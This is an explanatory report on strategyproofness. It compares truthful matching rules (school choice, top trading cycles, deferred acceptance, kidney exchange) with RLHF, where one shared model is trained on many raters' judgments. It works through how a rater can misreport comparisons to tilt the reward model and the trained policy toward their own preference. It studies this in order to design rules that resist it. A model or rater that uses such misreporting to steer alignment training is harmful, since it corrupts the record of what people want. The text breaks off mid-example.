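# Strategyproofness in matching markets and in training one shared AI model

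## Many raters, one model: the question and its terms

A rule that turns people's stated preferences into a decision is strategyproof when no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists have studied such rules in voting, auctions and matching markets. In a matching market, a clearinghouse decides who gets what, and prices play little or no part. In school choice, for example, families rank schools and a central office assigns the places. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors.

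More recently, a similar question has come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of many people who disagree, and one model then serves all of them. If someone can pull the model towards their own view by giving false judgments, the training data are no longer a reliable record of what people want. Matching theory has rules under which families and patients gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Whether alignment can use these rules depends mostly on whether participants receive separate things or all share one.

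### How a model learns from raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a three-step method for adjusting the behaviour of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

First, raters (called annotators or labelers in many papers) compare two candidate responses to a prompt, y and y′, and mark the better one. P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y′.

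Next, developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a number, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 0.7 predicts a split of two to one.

Last, they train the policy π, the rule by which the model responds to prompts, to make this quantity as large as possible:

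(expected reward under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL term measures how far the new policy has drifted from the starting model π_base, and a larger β allows more drift. Training produces a single policy, the *shared policy*, which answers everyone, regardless of who gave the feedback.

The second step relies on an assumption that Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) identify in RLHF methods in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, namely that there is one true reward function and human preferences reflect it, up to noise. This is reasonable when raters differ because one of them misread a response. But when they differ because they want different things from the model, there is no single true score to recover, and fitting one anyway amounts to a collective choice among their views. Halpern and colleagues call this preference aggregation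 and complain that the training objective determines the trade-offs while obscuring how it does so.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off a sedative without seeing a doctor. The model could answer fully (F), answer with caveats (C), redirect the user to a professional (R), or refuse (S). Raters 1 and 2 rank these behaviours F, C, R, S from best to worst, while rater 3 ranks them C, F, R, S. All three raters prefer either kind of answer to a redirection or a refusal, and they disagree only about whether the answer should include caveats.

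What does reward fitting do with them? Halpern and colleagues restate an older theorem for an idealised case in which the developers know the preference probabilities for every pair and can give each response any score they like. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward then ranks responses by their *Borda score*, which is the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. With four behaviours and every pair compared equally often, this comes to the same thing as giving each behaviour 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for its place in each rater's ranking. (Strictly, the theorem needs a finite best fit, and unanimous comparisons drive the score gaps to infinity. A trace of random error in the labels repairs this without changing the order.)

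| Behaviour | Points from raters 1 and 2 | Total if rater 3 reports C, F, R, S | Total if rater 3 reports C, R, S, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: answer fully | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C: answer with caveats | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| R: redirect | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S: refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If every rater is honest, F wins by 8 points to 7. But rater 3 can get a better result by lying about two of the six pairs, marking both the redirection and the refusal as better than the full answer. This takes two points from F, so C, rater 3's real favourite, wins.

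Training can turn a narrow lead in the reward model into a wide one in the policy. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(β·r) and rescales. With honest reports, two raters in three prefer F to C, so the fitted reward gap is close to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and training multiplies the odds of F against C by about 2^β. The odds double at β = 1 and grow about a thousandfold at β = 10. A rater who reverses the order of two scores may therefore change most of the responses users see.

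Actual training departs from this idealisation. Developers see only a sparse sample of comparisons, and one set of parameters has to score every response to every prompt. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, warns that the Borda reading can fail in deployed systems, for instance when the pipeline samples some kinds of response more often than others. A rater's incentive to lie also depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict. In this example, rater 3 would then have no influence, because raters 1 and 2 agree on every pair and would outvote any lie.

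### The case for social choice, and the trouble with strategic raters

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should consult social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their position paper, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, applies the theory to the practical questions of who should give feedback, what form it should take, and how developers should combine it. They expect principled answers to make the system fairer, make feedback on factual questions more accurate, and broaden public acceptance. In one of their proposals for RLHF, several raters instead of one would rank the responses to a prompt, and an explicit voting rule would merge the rankings before developers use them to train a reward model.

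People can still game an explicit rule, as a small example in the position paper shows. Three raters score a response from 0 to 10, and the system takes the average. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater honestly reports 3, the average is 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the third rater wanted. (The median would be 6 either way.) The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic voting result from the 1970s, shows that every reasonable voting rule, not just averaging, sometimes rewards misreporting.

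Other authors treat raters' incentives as a design problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic agents once they understand how their labels will be combined, and cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Borda-like behaviour of reward fitting can give them reason to misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters may be inattentive, ideologically motivated, or unrepresentative because of how the platform contracts them. Strategyproofness is relevant to strategic and ideologically motivated raters, but it can't make inattentive raters pay attention or make an unrepresentative pool representative. Theorems about incentives also can't establish how often real raters distort their labels on purpose, which has to be studied empirically.

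### What strategyproofness requires

Let ≻ᵢ be the true preference ranking of participant i, let ≻₋ᵢ stand for the reports of everyone else, and let f be the rule that turns a full set of reports into an outcome. The rule is strategyproof if, for every participant i, every true ranking ≻ᵢ, every false report ≻′ᵢ and every ≻₋ᵢ,

participant i does not prefer f(≻′ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) to f(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ).

The definition is strong because it requires honesty to be at least as good as lying for every ≻₋ᵢ, so participants don't need to guess what the others will report. One profitable lie in one situation is therefore enough to disqualify a rule, and rater 3's lie disqualifies Borda.

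When a rule uses chance, strategyproofness compares a participant's average utility across the possible outcomes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule for a single model strategyproof if an honest report gives each participant at least as much expected utility as any other report. The paper also requires *unanimity*, meaning that if all participants have the same preferences, the rule must choose what they all like best. Without some such condition, strategyproofness is trivial to achieve. The rule "always refuse, whatever the raters report" is strategyproof because nobody can influence it, but in the example it selects the behaviour that all three raters like least.

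The definition applies equally to schools and to chatbots, but the kind of outcome differs. In school choice, the outcome is a list with one entry per pupil, and the standard theory assumes that each pupil cares only about their own entry. This report calls such an outcome a *private assignment*. The assumption is a fairly reasonable idealisation, although some pupils want to go where their friends go. The behaviour of a shared policy is a *public outcome*, a single entry that applies to everyone. If the model answers the question about the sedative with caveats, rater 1 and rater 3 both get the caveats.

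The outcome is public in the AI case for two reasons. The technical reason is that the company trains one model. The other is that raters can have preferences about what happens to other people, which *Aggregation* calls "nosy" and distinguishes from private preferences. Its examples come from AI policy, such as not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. A rater with nosy preferences would care about the answers other users get even if every user had a separate model.

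Researchers sometimes draw the same line between fields. *Computational Social Choice* (2026), a research agenda, describes its subject as merging conflicting preferences into a collective outcome. It excludes work on school choice, course allocation and kidney exchange, though a footnote says that some people consider this work part of the field.

### The menu test

A second way to state strategyproofness uses menus, and it shows why the kind of outcome matters so much. A participant's *menu* is the set of outcomes that can result from all their possible reports when everyone else's reports are fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues, adapting work by Barberà and Peleg from 1990, prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each participant always receives their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other participants' reports.

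To prove this, suppose a strategyproof rule gives an honest participant x although their menu also contains y, which they like better. Since y is on the menu, they could get it by making a different report, which contradicts strategyproofness. So honest participants must always get their favourite from the menu. Conversely, suppose they always do, and that they cannot alter the menu. A false report can then only get them another item from the same menu, which they would like no better. Wojtowicz and colleagues state the result for preferences in which utility is linear in a fixed set of features, but the proof does not use that assumption, so it also applies to a choice among F, C, R and S.

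With private assignments, each person's menu contains options for their own part of the outcome. One pupil may choose between two schools and another among five, and each receives the one they like best. If two pupils face the same two schools and want different ones, both can be satisfied. The assignments must still be compatible, since two pupils cannot take the same last place, and much of matching theory is about designing menus that guarantee this.

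A public outcome is a single result that everyone shares, not one divided into parts. Everyone still has their own menu, but the same result has to be each person's favourite item on it.

The three raters show how demanding this is. Under the Borda rule, raters 1 and 2 together give F six points and C four, so rater 3 can make either F or C win but can never get R or S past F. Rater 3's menu is therefore {F, C}. Raters 2 and 3, reporting honestly, give F and C five points each and R only two, so rater 1's menu is also {F, C}. But rater 1 prefers F and rater 3 prefers C. A single outcome can't be both, so at least one of them can gain by lying. If F and C were places at two schools with room to spare, rater 1 would take F and rater 3 would take C, and there would be no conflict.

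A public rule can pass the test only if its menus never put two people in that position. A straight majority vote between F and C meets this condition here. Raters 1 and 2 both vote for F, so rater 3's menu shrinks to {F}. Raters 1 and 2 each face a split between the other two, so each has the menu {F, C} and gets F. The vote is strategyproof, but it leaves rater 3 with no influence on the result. A dictatorial rule, which always selects one fixed participant's favourite, also passes, though more crudely, because the dictator's menu contains every option and everyone else's contains only the dictator's choice.

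A designer can use the test to check exactly whether a rule is strategyproof, but it gives little help in finding such a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules with lotteries is a long-standing open problem, even when there are only finitely many alternatives.

### The argument from precedent

Economists designed truthful rules for people who have private preferences and a motive to misstate them, and cities and hospitals now use rules of that kind. Raters also have private preferences and sometimes a motive to misstate them. This similarity suggests that alignment researchers should borrow the rules, but it may not be enough to justify doing so.

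The practical half of this has solid support. The economist Alvin Roth, writing on the lessons of market design, draws on labour markets for doctors, kidney exchange, and school choice in New York City and Boston to argue that economists have gained significant experience in designing real markets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) come closest to advocating the step from there to alignment, in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*. They urge the field to adopt incentive compatibility, the design of rules under which participants serve the designer's goal by pursuing their own interests, and they mention stable matching among the applications of the underlying theory. But the self-interested agents in their proposal are mainly AI systems. In their opening illustration, two agents divide a cake, and whoever cuts must choose second. Each agent cares only about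 its own slice, so the example is a private assignment, which is the easy case.

Conitzer and colleagues draw on voting theory, so their case does not rest on matching markets either. Kidney exchange appears in the alignment literature, but for other purposes. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) treats the exchange as the system to be aligned with people's differing values, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use real human preferences over kidney allocation as test data. The full argument, from truthful school choice to truthful rating, therefore has no clear author and is best read as an inference that someone who knows both fields might draw.

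The main objection is also an inference, drawn from the menu test. Matching rules can be strategyproof because they give different people different things. If everyone must receive the same thing, that basis for the guarantee is gone, however well the rules perform in Boston. Roth himself offers a similar caution, writing that "all markets are different" at the level of detailed transactions and institutions.

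The two settings also differ in other ways. A pupil ranks the schools that the office will assign, whereas a rater compares a few sampled responses, and training then extends those comparisons to prompts and responses that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues single out this feature as distinctive of alignment. A pupil also attends the assigned school, but a rater hired through a crowdwork platform may never use the model, so it is less obvious what "doing better by misreporting" means for that rater. A rater who cares only about the fee has no reason to lie about sedatives, but also has little reason to think carefully about them.

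The objection counts against copying the rules of school choice into RLHF and expecting the guarantee to still hold. It does not show that every truthful rule for a shared policy is worthless. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify some that pass the menu test and respect unanimity, including a lottery over whose preferences the model will follow. The menu test applies unchanged, because its proof does not depend on whether the items on the menu are school places or chatbot behaviours.

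## How matching rules make truthful reports safe

The sedative example becomes a private assignment if the raters stop sharing a model. Suppose a company has built three personal assistants, each for a single user: one that answers fully (F), one that adds caveats (C) and one that redirects the user (R). There is no assistant that refuses. Each rater will get one assistant and cares only about which one they get. As before, raters 1 and 2 rank the assistants F, C, R, and rater 3 ranks them C, F, R.

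Economists have three standard procedures for deciding who gets what: serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) lists school seats, medical residencies, social housing, kidney exchange and refugee resettlement among the uses of top trading cycles and deferred acceptance. All three are strategyproof for the people who submit rankings, though this is much easier to see for some procedures than for others.

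### Serial dictatorship

The clearinghouse puts the participants in a fixed order, and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. If the order is 1, 2, 3, then rater 1 takes F, rater 2 takes C and rater 3 gets R.

In serial dictatorship, a participant's menu is whatever remains when their turn comes. Only the people ahead of them can affect that menu, and an honest report gets them their favourite item on it, which proves that the rule is strategyproof. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) uses serial dictatorship as its benchmark because the usual explanation of the rule already describes each participant's menu.

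However, the rule does not account for existing claims. For example, if rater 3 already had F but came last in the order, they would lose it and end up with R. People who could lose what they already have might then refuse to take part.

### Top trading cycles

Now suppose rater 1 starts out owning assistant C, rater 2 owns R and rater 3 owns F. This is the "housing market" that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced in 1974, in which each trader brings one indivisible good and nobody uses money. Shapley and Scarf credited the trading procedure to the mathematician David Gale. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Gale suggested it to Scarf at one of Scarf's early presentations of the model. The procedure works as follows.

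1. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite item among those still in the market. People who like their own item best point to themselves.
2. The clearinghouse looks for a cycle of people, each pointing to the next. There is always at least one, because anyone who follows the arrows through a finite group must eventually return to somebody they have already passed.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the item they are pointing to and leaves.
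4. Those who remain point again, and the process repeats until nobody is left.

In the first round, raters 1 and 2 both point to rater 3, who owns F, and rater 3 points to rater 1, who owns C. Raters 1 and 3 form a cycle, so rater 1 gets F and rater 3 gets C. Rater 2 is now the only one left, so they point to themselves and keep R.

No one could have gained by lying. The first step in proving this is to show that the order in which the clearinghouse clears cycles doesn't matter. Each person has only one outgoing arrow, so two cycles never overlap. If the clearinghouse clears one cycle first, everyone in the other still has their target in the market and keeps pointing to it, so they make the same trades later.

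For any participant i, suppose the clearinghouse delays drawing i's arrow for as long as it can. It repeatedly clears cycles among the other participants and redraws their arrows until no cycle remains. Let M be the set of items still in the market. The clearinghouse has not yet used i's report, so i cannot influence M.

Following the arrows from the owner of any item in M always leads to i, because no cycles remain and i is the only person without an arrow. So whichever item in M participant i points to, a cycle closes and i gets that item. M is therefore i's menu, and i gets their favourite item on it by reporting honestly. The order in which cycles are cleared makes no difference, so i receives the same item when the clearinghouse runs the procedure in the ordinary way.

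This proof comes from Gonczarowski and colleagues. They report that a 2024 survey by Thayer Morrill and Alvin Roth adopted it, and that the two thought they might have explained the rule more clearly to school districts if they had known the proof earlier. The original proof, in Roth (1982), *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, compares what happens when participant i reports honestly with what happens when i lies. Its main step shows that once a trail of arrows leads from an owner to i, it stays in place for as long as i stays in the market. An item that i could have gotten early by lying is therefore still available later, so i loses nothing by trying for better items first.

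The clearinghouse can clear the trade between raters 1 and 3 without looking at rater 2's report. Only R is then left, so rater 2's menu is {R} whatever rater 2 reports. If we hold back rater 1's arrow, rater 2 points to rater 3 and rater 3 points to rater 1, so there is no cycle to clear and rater 1's menu is {F, C, R}. The menu includes R because rater 1 could point to rater 2 and complete a three-way trade. Rater 3's menu is also {F, C, R}. Raters 1 and 3 want different things from the same menu and both get what they want, which was impossible when they shared one model.

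Roth also shows that the result looks like the outcome of a market with prices. Items that leave in the same round have the same price, and items that leave earlier cost more. For example, F and C might cost 2 tokens each and R 1 token. Everyone sells what they own and buys the best item they can afford. Rater 2 can afford only R, while the other two can afford anything. The tokens are used only in the proof, and nobody has to pay.

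Top trading cycles never leaves anyone with something they like less than what they brought. It is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* reports Jinpeng Ma's 1994 theorem that, when nobody is indifferent between items, no other strategyproof rule has both properties. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, shows that the result still holds if Pareto efficiency is replaced with the much weaker requirement that no two people would want to swap afterwards.

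None of this helps rater 2, who ends up with their least favourite assistant because neither of the others wants R.

### Deferred acceptance

Pupils don't usually own school places, but each school has a priority list, perhaps based on siblings and distance. The clearinghouse can still use top trading cycles if it treats the highest-priority pupil at each school as owning a place there that they can trade. But some cities may not want pupils to trade their priorities. They may want to be able to tell every disappointed family that the school they preferred filled up with children who had higher priority there. An assignment is called *stable* if this is true for every such family and no place is left empty that a pupil would rather have.

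In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), Gale and Shapley showed how to find a stable assignment. In the student-proposing version of their procedure, each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to the next school on their list, and a school may drop a student it was holding if someone with higher priority applies. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

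To run this with the three assistants, each one needs a priority list. Let the former owners come first:

- F: rater 3, then 1, then 2
- C: rater 1, then 2, then 3
- R: rater 2, then 1, then 3

Raters 1 and 2 apply for F, and rater 3 applies for C. Rater 1 has priority over rater 2 for F, so rater 2 is rejected and applies for C. Rater 2 displaces rater 3, who applies for F and displaces rater 1. Rater 1 then applies for C and displaces rater 2, who takes R. Each rater ends up with the assistant they owned in the trading example.

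Raters 1 and 3 would both like to swap, but deferred acceptance does not allow it. The swap would give C to rater 3, even though rater 2 has a stronger claim to it and prefers it to R. Top trading cycles makes the swap. The two procedures reach different results from the same rankings and top priorities, and both are strategyproof for the raters.

With deferred acceptance, a participant's menu is harder to find. Gonczarowski and colleagues find student i's menu by removing i and running the procedure in reverse, with schools making offers in order of priority and each student holding on to the best offer so far. The menu consists of every school that ranks i above a student it admits in this run, or that still has a free place.

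The reversal is necessary to get the menu right. Suppose the clearinghouse took rater 1 out and let the other raters apply as usual. Rater 2 would get F and rater 3 would get C. Rater 1 has priority over rater 2 for F, so F would wrongly appear on rater 1's menu. If rater 1 claimed F, rater 2 would move to C and displace rater 3, who would then take F from rater 1. With the offers reversed, rater 2 gets C and rater 3 gets F, so F is correctly left off rater 1's menu.

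The table shows the menus under all three rules, with the item each rater receives after the arrow.

| Rule | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, order 1, 2, 3 | {F, C, R} → F | {C, R} → C | {R} → R |
| Top trading cycles | {F, C, R} → F | {R} → R | {F, C, R} → C |
| Deferred acceptance | {C, R} → C | {R} → R | {F, R} → F |

To see why the recipe works, suppose each school has one place and student i is present in the reversed procedure but turns down every offer. The schools that make i an offer are exactly those in the recipe, since a school works down its list and reaches i only if nobody it ranks higher has kept its offer. This set of schools, M, does not depend on i's report. Let h be the school in M that ranks highest on whatever list i submits. Then i is assigned to h, for two reasons.

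- **The result is at least as good as h.** Let i hold on to h's offer when it comes. This can only reduce the number of offers that schools make to others and to i, so nothing higher on i's list turns up. The outcome is a stable assignment in which i goes to h. Gale and Shapley's procedure gives every student the best school they could have in any stable assignment, so i gets h or something higher on the list.
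- **The result is no better than h.** Suppose i got a better school, h*. Cut everything below h* from i's list. The assignment remains stable. A known theorem says that all stable assignments leave the same students without a place, so the reversed procedure must also place i with the shortened list. That requires an offer from h* or a school above it. But the first such offer reaches i before i has accepted anything, so the school that makes it belongs to M, which contradicts the choice of h.

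So i always gets the item in M that ranks highest on the submitted list, and can do no better than to submit an honest list. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved this guarantee long before anyone had the recipe. The guarantee covers only the side that applies. Roth also proved that no procedure can always produce a stable assignment and make honesty safe for both sides, which matters when the schools or hospitals also have preferences they could misstate.

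The argument for deferred acceptance is longer than the one for top trading cycles, and Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that the usual description offers no equally simple way to see the guarantee. They consider descriptions that go through each applicant's list from the top down, work out the complete assignment, and let one applicant choose from their menu along the way. Such a description of top trading cycles needs to track only one provisional assignment, while one of deferred acceptance with n applicants needs about as much bookkeeping as tracking n provisional assignments in parallel. A clearinghouse can avoid this problem by using the recipe to explain the rule to each family.

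### Why the voting theorem does not apply

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorial rule is strategyproof when there are three or more possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order. Top trading cycles looks like a counterexample, because each complete allocation is a single outcome. With three raters, the rule uses their reports to choose one of six possible allocations, such as "rater 1 gets F, rater 2 gets R, rater 3 gets C", without making anyone a dictator.

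The explanation lies in how the raters can rank those six allocations. Write FRC for the one just described, giving the items of raters 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Since each rater cares only about their own item, their rankings of the allocations are full of ties:

| | Tied for first | Tied for second | Tied for third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | FCR, FRC | CFR, CRF | RFC, RCF |
| Rater 2 | CFR, RFC | FCR, RCF | FRC, CRF |
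| Rater 3 | FRC, RFC | CRF, RCF | FCR, CFR |

There are 720 ways to rank six alternatives without ties, and 4,683 if ties are allowed. A rater who cares only about their own item can have just six of these rankings, one for each way of ordering F, C and R. All six contain ties, so none of them is among the 720. The theorem applies only if people could rank the alternatives in any order, for example with FRC first and FCR last. Rater 1 can't have this ranking, because both allocations give rater 1 the same assistant.

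If the restriction fails, the guarantee can fail too. Suppose rater 2 is the one coming off the sedative, and rater 1 cares above all that rater 2 gets full answers. If rater 1 ranks the assistants honestly, top trading cycles gives rater 1 F and leaves rater 2 with R. If rater 1 falsely puts R first, the three-way trade goes ahead, and rater 1 gets R, rater 2 gets F and rater 3 gets C. Rater 1 therefore gains by lying, even though the procedure has not changed.

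A rater would need a fairly strong concern for others to do this. Top trading cycles is also *nonbossy*, meaning that nobody can change what others receive without changing their own assignment, so rater 1 has to give up F to help rater 2. If rater 1 cared about the others only when choosing between outcomes that gave rater 1 equally good assistants, reporting truthfully would still be best.

Deferred acceptance doesn't have this extra protection. In the example, rater 2 gets R whatever they report. But if rater 2 falsely puts R first, nobody displaces anybody, and raters 1 and 3 get their favourites, F and C. Rater 2 loses nothing by lying, so they would lie if they had even slight goodwill towards the others.

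Serial dictatorship lets later participants affect the outcome only when earlier ones have ties among their favourites. Each participant in turn keeps only their favourites among the remaining alternatives. When the alternatives are the six allocations, rater 1 is indifferent between FCR and FRC and keeps both, so rater 2 can choose between them and picks FCR. If the alternatives are instead the four possible behaviours of a shared policy, rater 1 keeps only F, which leaves raters 2 and 3 nothing to decide. The rule is still strategyproof, but it is now a dictatorship. With a thousand raters, it would ignore 999 of them unless the first was indifferent between two or more favourite behaviours.

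### How much choice a designer has

With private assignments, a designer can choose from many truthful rules. Much of what economists know about these rules concerns a stronger requirement than strategyproofness. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport together in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Szilvia Pápai showed that this is equivalent to being strategyproof and nonbossy. Deferred acceptance is not group strategyproof because rater 2 can help the other two without becoming worse off.

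*Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) characterises a large family of group strategyproof and Pareto-efficient rules for people who each need one item. Trading works as in top trading cycles, but the designer decides who owns what at the start and who inherits what later. When someone leaves with one item, anything else they owned passes to people who are still in the market. Serial dictatorship is the special case in which one person owns everything, takes one item and leaves the rest to the next in line. Gale's version of top trading cycles, in which everyone starts with one item, is another special case. Rules between these two can, for example, give a tenant their own flat and distribute the empty ones by seniority.

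Pápai also required that no two people can gain by jointly misreporting and then swapping what they get, in cases where neither could have changed their own item by misreporting alone. Her family therefore leaves out some efficient and group strategyproof rules. *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources* (Pycia and Ünver, 2017) drops this condition and finds all the efficient and group strategyproof rules. The larger class adds a *broker*, who controls an item and may trade it but can't keep it while others remain in the market.

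Suppose three people all rank the items F, C, R from best to worst. Person 1 is the broker of F, person 2 owns C and person 3 owns R. If person 1 owned F, they would keep it, but as a broker they must point to the best item other than F, which is C. Person 2 points to F, so persons 1 and 2 trade, and person 3 keeps R. If person 1 had ranked R above C, person 3 would have got F. Pycia and Ünver give an example in which a brokered rule spreads benefits more equally than any of Pápai's rules.

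Their main theorem is that a rule is group strategyproof and Pareto efficient exactly when it belongs to this class. The designer can assign control rights in many ways, subject to some consistency conditions, which mostly ensure that the set of items a person could obtain never shrinks while that person waits. If people could lose an option by waiting, they would have a reason to exaggerate how much they want it now.

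An earlier working paper of the same title by Pycia and Ünver links this to voting theory. It shows that the rules in the class are also those that are strategyproof for individuals and always select the best allocation according to some collective ranking of the type Kenneth Arrow studied. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a close relative of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, leaves only dictatorships when people may rank the alternatives in any way they like, but many other rules are possible with private assignments.

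This freedom shrinks if a group strategyproof rule must also treat all items alike, so that renaming them makes no difference. Only serial dictatorships then remain, an older theorem by Lars-Gunnar Svensson that Pycia and Ünver derive from their result. The freedom also depends on which ties are allowed. It helps that people are indifferent about what others get, but if they can also be indifferent between items for themselves, no rule is both group strategyproof and Pareto efficient, as Lars Ehlers proved in 2002.

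### Trading kidneys

Kidney exchange is the best-known attempt to apply top trading cycles in medicine. Buying or selling an organ is a felony in the United States, so patients can't buy a kidney. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004), in *Kidney Exchange*, noticed that a patient with a willing but incompatible donor is much like someone who owns a house and would prefer another. Each patient ranks the compatible kidneys of other donors, and the patient-donor pairs trade along cycles. If only such pairs take part, the patients' rankings are strict, and each donor wants what their patient wants, Roth's 1982 theorem applies directly.

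A clearinghouse can't assign kidneys from deceased donors like vacant houses, because nobody knows which kidneys will arrive or when. Patients wait for them on a list, which has no counterpart in the housing market. Some hospitals already allowed a donor to give a kidney to somebody on the list in return for high priority there for the donor's own patient. Roth and colleagues built this exchange into the procedure by letting patients rank "priority on the waiting list" among the kidneys.

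This creates chains as well as cycles. At one end of a chain, a patient opts for priority on the list. That patient's donor gives to another patient, whose donor gives to another, and so on, until the donor at the far end can give to someone on the list. The clearinghouse first carries out all cycles. Once no cycles remain, every pair left is the start of some chain. Unlike cycles, chains can overlap, so the clearinghouse must choose one, and the guarantee depends on how it chooses.

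Picking the longest chain isn't strategyproof, though it is attractive because it involves the most patients. In one example with twelve pairs, patient 4 prefers kidney 9 to kidney 1 and kidney 1 to kidney 8, and receives kidney 8 by reporting this honestly. If the patient instead ranks kidney 1 above kidney 9, a chain that includes them becomes the longest, and they get kidney 1. The rule fails the menu test because the patient's own report affects which kidneys they can get.

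Roth and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the clearinghouse instead ranks the pairs in advance and picks the chain that starts with the highest-priority pair. If the clearinghouse also keeps the donor at the far end of the chain available for later rounds, the result is Pareto efficient for the participating pairs. Alternatively, it can send some of those donors' kidneys straight to the waiting list. One version does this with kidneys from blood type O donors, which are in particular demand. This helps patients who have no donor of their own but gives up some efficiency for the pairs.

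To estimate the benefits, the paper simulates groups of 100 patient–donor pairs. With no exchange, patients use about 55% of the willing donors' kidneys. Swaps between two pairs raise this to 73.5%, and the full system of cycles and chains raises it to between 88% and 89.5%. The number of type O patients who have a willing donor but must still join the ordinary waiting list falls from 27.6 to fewer than 6. These results come from simulations that assume preferences where the authors had no data, for instance on how many patients would accept priority on the list in exchange for a living donor's kidney.

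The truthfulness result covers only the ranking that a patient submits at one time. Roth and colleagues point out that patients may have other strategies, such as registering at several transplant centres.

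## Where the guarantees stop in school choice and kidney exchange

The truthfulness theorems for matching show that a person who submits one ranking and cares only about the item they receive can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Real clearinghouses also involve schools, hospitals and officials, and the people who submit rankings don't always behave as the theorems assume.

### The side that receives applications

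Deferred acceptance makes honesty safe only for applicants, and Roth proved in 1982 that no stable procedure can make it safe for both sides of a market. A market with two doctors and two hospital training programmes shows why. Doctors 1 and 2 apply to programmes A and B, which have one post each. Doctor 1 prefers A and doctor 2 prefers B, but A prefers doctor 2 and B prefers doctor 1. One stable assignment gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both programmes theirs.

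If the procedure picks the assignment that the doctors prefer, programme A can gain by pretending that doctor 1 is unacceptable, because the only stable assignment left then sends doctor 2 to A. If the procedure picks the assignment that the programmes prefer, doctor 1 can gain by pretending that only A is acceptable, because the only stable assignment left then gives doctor 1 that post.

The designer can still choose to make it safe for applicants to report their true preferences, as the American residency match does according to the blog post *why is being truthful a good thing* (2016). The designer can do this for the programmes instead only if each has a single post. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) showed that no stable procedure makes honesty safe for colleges that admit several students.

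For example, suppose programme A has two posts, programme B has one, and there are three doctors. A ranks them 1, 2, 3 and B ranks them 2, 1, 3. Doctor 1 prefers B, while doctors 2 and 3 prefer A. If the programmes make offers according to their true rankings, A first makes offers to doctors 1 and 2, and B to doctor 2. Doctor 2 chooses A, so B makes an offer to doctor 1, who leaves A for B. A then fills its second post with doctor 3 and ends up with doctors 2 and 3. If A had left doctor 2 off its list, B would have hired doctor 2 and never made an offer to doctor 1, so A would have had doctors 1 and 3, which it prefers. Each set of lists has only one stable assignment, so A would gain from this lie under any stable procedure.

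Many school systems avoid this problem because the schools have nothing to report. If published rules about siblings and distance determine a school's priority list, the school can't misstate it.

### Hospitals that keep their easy cases

Roth and colleagues designed their kidney exchange around the incentives of patients and their surgeons. But as exchanges grew to cover many hospitals, transplant centre directors began deciding which patient–donor pairs to enter. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, report that some hospitals were already matching their easy pairs internally and entering only the hard ones. Most exchanges also did not use the trading procedure that Roth and colleagues proposed in 2004. Roughly, they looked for the set of swaps that gave the most transplants among the pairs entered, often with extra weight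 for some patients.

*Mix and Match* (Ashlagi, Kash and colleagues, 2010) uses a small example to show how this rewards hospitals for withholding pairs. Seven pairs stand in a row, and each can swap only with a neighbour. Hospital 1 has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital 2 has pairs 2, 3 and 7. Since seven is odd, at least one patient must go unmatched.

- **If the patient who misses out is from hospital 1:** the hospital can withhold pairs 5 and 6 and swap them itself. The exchange then gets the most transplants by matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all four of hospital 1's patients receive a kidney.
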